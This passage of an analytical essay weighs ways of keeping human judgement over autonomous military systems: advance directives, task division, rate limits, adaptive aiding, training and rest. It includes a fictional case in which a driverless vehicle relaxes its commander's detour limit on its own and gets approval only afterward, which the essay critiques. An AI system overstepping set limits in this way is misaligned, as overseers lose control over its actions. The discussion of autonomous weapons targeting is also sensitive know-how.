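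AI agents have quickly become better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave them real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the company's new model reached 41.3 percent. People still do better on most of these projects, but no longer on nearly all of them.

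The planners' more specific reason for keeping people was that somebody must step in when something unforeseen happens. Driverless cars suggest that this reason still has some force, because a machine can be much safer than a person on average and still do something that almost no person would do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. It also reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round the highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

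The strongest remaining argument for a human supervisor is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This argument no longer depends on people being more intelligent. Augmentation would help only if it made operators better at recognising unusual cases, and machines may get better at that too.

### Where the money goes

US spending seems to favor machines. Breaking Defense reports a US funding request of almost $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Davis and colleagues say that biotechnology accounted for less than 4 percent of DARPA's funding in 2024. DARPA's budget that year was about $4 billion, so biotechnology received at most around $160 million. The autonomy request is more than 300 times that amount.

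The comparison exaggerates the difference in priority. One figure is a request to Congress, and the other covers research at a single agency two or three years earlier. Biotechnology includes much besides augmentation, and other agencies also pay for augmentation research. Drones are also far more expensive than drugs. An air force could supply all its drone operators with modafinil for less than the price of one fighter jet, so it could adopt augmentation widely without a visible change in its budget.

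More spending on drones doesn't necessarily mean fewer operators either. Herr noted that hundreds of people, from analysts to mechanics, supported each drone mission. If the new drones need supervision, buying thousands of them will increase demand for people who can supervise several at once, and strengthen the case for augmenting those people. That case will weaken if the drones can find and attack targets alone. The number of drones an air force plans to assign to each person is therefore a better sign of its intentions than its drone budget.

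### Which operators would still benefit?

Rivalry is likely to push armed forces in both directions, depending on the job. Augmentation loses its point where the machine is faster, makes few mistakes and would lose the fight by waiting:

- **Last-ditch missile defence.** The enemy sets the pace, and a fifth off the operator's time rarely changes the result.
- **Close air combat.** Machines react several times faster than people, and both sides know who the enemy is.
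- **Repairing software under attack.** Attackers move at machine speed, and defenders can usually reverse a bad repair.
- **Guiding a drone through jamming.** Once the signal is gone, the operator can do nothing. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with software that completes the attack alone.

The last of these has little to do with how fast operators think. If an enemy jams the link, even an alert operator loses control, so jamming may push armed forces toward autonomy as strongly as the race for speed does.

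Augmentation may still be useful where a person has minutes rather than seconds, has information the machine lacks, and can prevent something irreversible. Examples include an officer reviewing a strike on a building near a school, an air defence officer with a minute to decide about an ambiguous track, and a tired commander three days into a battle. In these roles, the most plausible benefit is keeping an exhausted person close to their normal judgement, which is optimisation. That has some value even when a rival has faster machines, because the time available depends on the decision as well as on the enemy.

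Long watches are harder to classify. The case for stimulation looked strongest there, but machines are also good at noticing a rare signal on a screen, and they don't tire. An armed force could let software keep watch and wake a person when something appears. The operator would then need less help staying attentive and more help understanding a strange situation quickly, which is much harder to provide with a drug or an electric current.

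Some operators will also keep their jobs because a government insists that a person decide, however well the machine performs. The market for augmentation may therefore depend more on policy than on performance. A government that requires human judgement over the use of force has a reason to keep its operators fit to judge, but it loses that reason if it drops the requirement because a rival is faster.

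## Can human control be kept without changing the human?

A government that wants people to make decisions about force does not have to augment them. It can move their decisions earlier, give some of their tasks to machines, slow the machines down, or provide better displays, training and rest. These alternatives leave the operator's brain as it is, but they slow operations, require more staff or reduce the freedom to adapt.

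### Setting limits before the mission

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, in which a commander would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can supervise it. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide for themselves. Devitt argues that training can speed up gut reactions but not careful reasoning, so the reasoning has to happen before the mission.

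The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would simulate a fast system in slow motion and work through each of its decisions. The directive would describe the system's weaknesses, the conditions it can handle and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals, tolerance for risk and who is responsible for what. Like a patient's consent, the directive would carry little moral weight if advisers had kept important facts from the commander who signed it.

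Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, shows how such limits could work for an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. The weapon can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when tanks may be out but farmers probably aren't. The commander can also require a match from several sensors before the weapon attacks, and give it a list of markings so that it never attacks anything that bears them.

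Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out a choice its user has already made, and "will-offloading" if the user defers to it instead of choosing. On this view, a weapon with nobody in the loop can be under better control than one whose operator approves every target. To use the anti-tank weapon responsibly, the commander has to think about what else might be in the area. An analyst who accepts whatever a targeting program recommends has handed over that thinking, even though a person authorises every strike. But a commander who copied yesterday's limits without reading them would be offloading too, so whether a system is will-extending or will-offloading depends partly on how people use it.

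Wood's standard for control is easy to meet. In Wood's view, a soldier who fires blindly into the air still controls the rifle, but uses it criminally. Wood requires users to understand a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, but argues that people control only the process they start, not its outcome. This standard is a reasonable basis for holding commanders responsible, but it protects civilians less than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires the weapon to hold fire whenever the people in charge would.

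### When something unexpected happens

Devitt admits that plenty of medical evidence shows advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not depart from the agreement.

The battlefield can still change after a commander authorises an attack. If there is a 2 percent chance each hour that civilians will move into the target area, a one-hour authorisation carries a 2 percent risk that they will arrive while it is in force, and an eight-hour authorisation carries a 15 percent risk. Shorter authorisations are therefore safer, but commanders have to renew them more often.

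A directive's default also matters. An unfamiliar situation is a reason to stop if the directive allows an attack only when every listed condition holds, but it may end in a strike if the directive allows an attack unless a listed exception applies. The cautious default is better for civilians, but it works only if the machine can detect that something is wrong, and the directive's wording cannot correct a sensor's mistake. Devitt describes a sensor that reports a truck with 95 percent confidence when the object is actually cardboard wheels set out by an enemy.

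In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. They want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", based on the military practice of mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, which could then respond to events their orders did not mention.

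In a fictional example, a driverless vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 percent to the journey time and to recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and going around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it is in a radio dead zone and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

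The vehicle copes well with the surprise. Nobody had planned for the tree, but the commander's priorities were clear, and the soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited. The story is less convincing as an example of control, because the vehicle relaxed a limit on its own and got approval only afterward. That is tolerable for a detour, since the vehicle can turn back. But if a drone relaxed its target list in a dead zone, later approval could not undo the resulting deaths. A commander could sensibly let machines adapt their routes and timing while making the limits on force absolute.

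Prior consent can therefore cover some events nobody foresaw, as long as the machine detects that its instructions no longer fit the situation and has a safe fallback. It does not cover an attack on a civilian aircraft that the machine misidentifies with high confidence as an authorised target.

### Giving machines the fast tasks

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, proposes dividing work between people and machines by speed. The essay is about the contest to influence what people think and do, but it bases the proposal on Boyd's general decision cycle. Machines would observe, orient and act at their own pace. People would set the aims and limits for all three steps and make the decision themselves. Murray and colleagues reject letting machines decide as well, because the added speed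 would weaken accountability for the use of force.

In the earlier missile example, the ship's crew needed 18 seconds, eight of which the operator spent understanding the situation and giving the command. If software did both in a total of one second, the crew would need 11 seconds. That would save seven seconds, whereas a drug that made the operator a fifth faster at everything would save about two and a half. But 11 seconds is still far too long for the missile that flies twice as fast, so somebody would have to authorise the system beforehand to fire at that one.

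Under this arrangement, the operator still relies on the software's interpretation of the situation. If the software has mistaken an airliner for a missile, spending five seconds deciding carefully whether to shoot down a missile won't help. The proposal has people set the engagement criteria throughout, which partly answers Annett and Giordano's own earlier objection to a last-minute veto. The design has not yet been tested in a trial.

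Dividing tasks between humans and machines works best when the machines' tasks involve little judgement about whom to attack. Drones can keep formation, avoid collisions and manage fuel without the pilot's input. Identifying an ambiguous aircraft is harder to hand over, because that identification is most of the decision about whether to attack.

### Slowing the machines down

An air force could instead limit how often its drones ask for decisions. In the earlier example, each of five drones makes a request every 30 seconds, and a pilot who averages five seconds per decision answers after 30 seconds on average. If the software held each drone to one request a minute, the average wait for an answer would fall to about nine seconds. Making the pilot a fifth faster would reduce it only to 12 seconds. But the drones would get less done under the limit, because each could request only half as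 many decisions.

A compulsory pause before each approval is riskier. It would stop the pilot from approving targets at a glance, but if each request took at least eight seconds and a new one arrived every six, the backlog would keep growing, so the air force would also have to reduce the number of requests. Crews have to understand how the pause works, or a misunderstood order can undo it, as in the second Patriot shootdown.

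Hepworth and colleagues explain why armed forces resist such limits. Direct human control gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful against an opponent who is also trying to decide faster. It can also depend on a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam.

Two rivals might both be safer if their weapons always waited ten seconds for a person to decide. But if one side secretly removed the delay, it could shoot first, and each side would suspect the other of planning to remove it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to confirm a delay in software. Even if a demonstration showed that a weapon could wait, a government could remove the delay with an update on the first day of a war.

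A government can slow down without its rivals' agreement where waiting does little harm. A planned strike on a building can usually wait ten minutes for a second review, but a ship under missile attack has to respond sooner than that. Designers can also apply the delay only to orders to fire, so that an order to stop still works at once.

### Better displays and adaptive aiding

A good display can spare an operator from watching for hours while nothing happens. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean autonomously and switches to remote operation when a person needs to oversee something, such as avoiding a collision. Software could compress the uneventful stretches of its log and highlight changes. The operator would then have less to watch, but would depend on the software to recognise which events matter.

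Wood warns that if people see a machine's recommendation first, it shapes everything they think afterwards. A display could instead show an aircraft's height, speed and position, prompt the pilot for a judgement, and only then reveal the software's label. That would give the air force an independent second opinion, but it would take a few more seconds.

Adaptive aiding goes further by shifting work to the machine when sensors indicate that the operator is overloaded. *Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption in Human-Machine Teaming Training Scenarios* (McConville, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) lists signs software can use, including heart rhythm, skin conductance, eye activity, breathing and the brain's electrical activity.

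The US Air Force researcher Glenn Wilson and two colleagues tested the idea in 2000, using NASA's multitasking battery. When the software detected a high workload, it switched off two of the four tasks, and errors on the other two fell by between a third and a half. This is unsurprising, because people with less to do make fewer mistakes. In a more informative 2007 experiment by Wilson and Christopher Russell, people supervising simulated drones did better when their physiological signals triggered the help than when it came at random times, and better still when the software used a threshold set for each person.

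Handing work back to the operator can help too. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people do two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored a simulated engine. The participants noticed few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures. This suggests that briefly returning a task to operators can keep them attentive without drugs or electrical stimulation, although this is only possible when the task can be done without automation for that time.

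The sensors will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a pilot is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and the software detects 90 percent of those moments but also raises a false alarm during 10 percent of the rest. In 100 minutes, it would step in correctly for four and a half minutes and needlessly for nine and a half. The needless interventions matter little if the software only takes over formation flying. They could be disastrous if it also took over the approval of targets, because pilots are most likely to be overloaded when the situation is most confusing. The drones should therefore become slower to fire when the software detects signs of overload.

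The British and German planners would count some of this as augmentation. The UK Ministry of Defence study calls collecting and analysing data on human performance "the foundation of future human augmentation". But a heart monitor doesn't alter anyone's judgement, so it doesn't raise the doubts about control that a drug or an implant does. It does give commanders intimate data about the people they supervise, who may worry about losing their jobs over a bad reading.

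### Training and rest

*Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (Beagle, 2025) presents education as the US Army's answer to warfare that outpaces human thought. Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, who then commanded the Army's Combined Arms Center, reports that one group of non-commissioned officers scored 62 percent on a test of data skills before a course and 92 percent afterwards. They clearly learned the material, but the test measured knowledge rather than speed or vigilance, and Beagle mentions no comparison group. Such training can also take a long time, as some courses at the Army's cyber school include more than 1,300 hours of data science, or over 160 eight-hour days.

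In another of Beagle's examples, which is closer to the operator's problem, the Army has begun sending instructors and equipment suppliers to teach units how a new system fits in with everything they already use. Such training could have prepared the Patriot officer who did not realise what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

McConville and colleagues propose a simulator that makes the next scenario harder or easier according to the trainee's performance and signs of mental load. Trainees would continue until they reached a fixed standard, whereas many armed forces fix the length of a course and accept that some graduates will be more competent than others. A pilot might begin with two drones and receive a third only after mastering those. This would also give the air force some evidence of how many drones each pilot can handle, although it would make courses harder to schedule.

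Rest most directly improves vigilance. In Mackworth's wartime research, people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks largely avoided the usual decline in vigilance. An air defence unit could do the same, but it would need two operators for every screen. The pilot of a single-seat fighter has nobody to hand over to, so an air force can only limit the length of the patrol and make sure the pilot has slept.

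### What each alternative does for the pilot

The pilot with five drones may face all three speed problems: too little time, too many decisions and long idle watches. The alternatives affect them differently:

| Alternative | Too little time | Too many decisions | Idle watches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Solves it for threats that the limits cover | Helps, because the drones ask less often | Helps if the drones can act without a watcher | The limits may be out of date |
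| Fast tasks left to machines | Helps if the judgement itself is quick | Helps a lot | May make them worse | The pilot depends on the software's picture |
| Slower machines | Helps only if the enemy allows it | Helps a lot | No effect | The drones do less |
| Better displays and adaptive aiding | Helps slightly | Helps at busy moments | Helps if the software gives some work back | The software may step in at the wrong time |
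| Training and rest | Helps with familiar situations | Helps somewhat | Rest helps most | More instructors and operators |

Having too many decisions is the easiest of the three to fix. If software answered a third of the drones' requests, such as those about fuel and routes, the pilot's average response time would fall from 30 seconds to about 11. Removing one drone would cut it to 15 seconds. Either change would help roughly as much as making the pilot a fifth faster.

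An air force could combine all five. Before take-off, a commander might confine the drones for 40 minutes to an area away from civilian air routes. The orders could let them shoot down incoming missiles on their own but require the pilot's approval to attack an aircraft. The drones would handle their own flying and hold back minor requests during a fight. The pilot would be rested and would have practised with misleading labels.

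Suppose an airliner then diverts into the area in an emergency, and the software labels it hostile. Under these orders the drones hold fire and refer the decision to the pilot, who sees the aircraft's height and speed before the label. If nothing else is happening, the pilot probably has time to recognise it as an airliner.

If enemy fighters are nearby and an unfamiliar aircraft might be one of them, the pilot may have only a few seconds to identify it, and none of the five alternatives can guarantee enough time. The commander has to decide beforehand whether the drones should keep waiting, which may get the pilot killed, or fire, which may kill everyone on an airliner. A pilot who was a fifth faster would run out of time slightly less often, but the commander would still have to make that decision.
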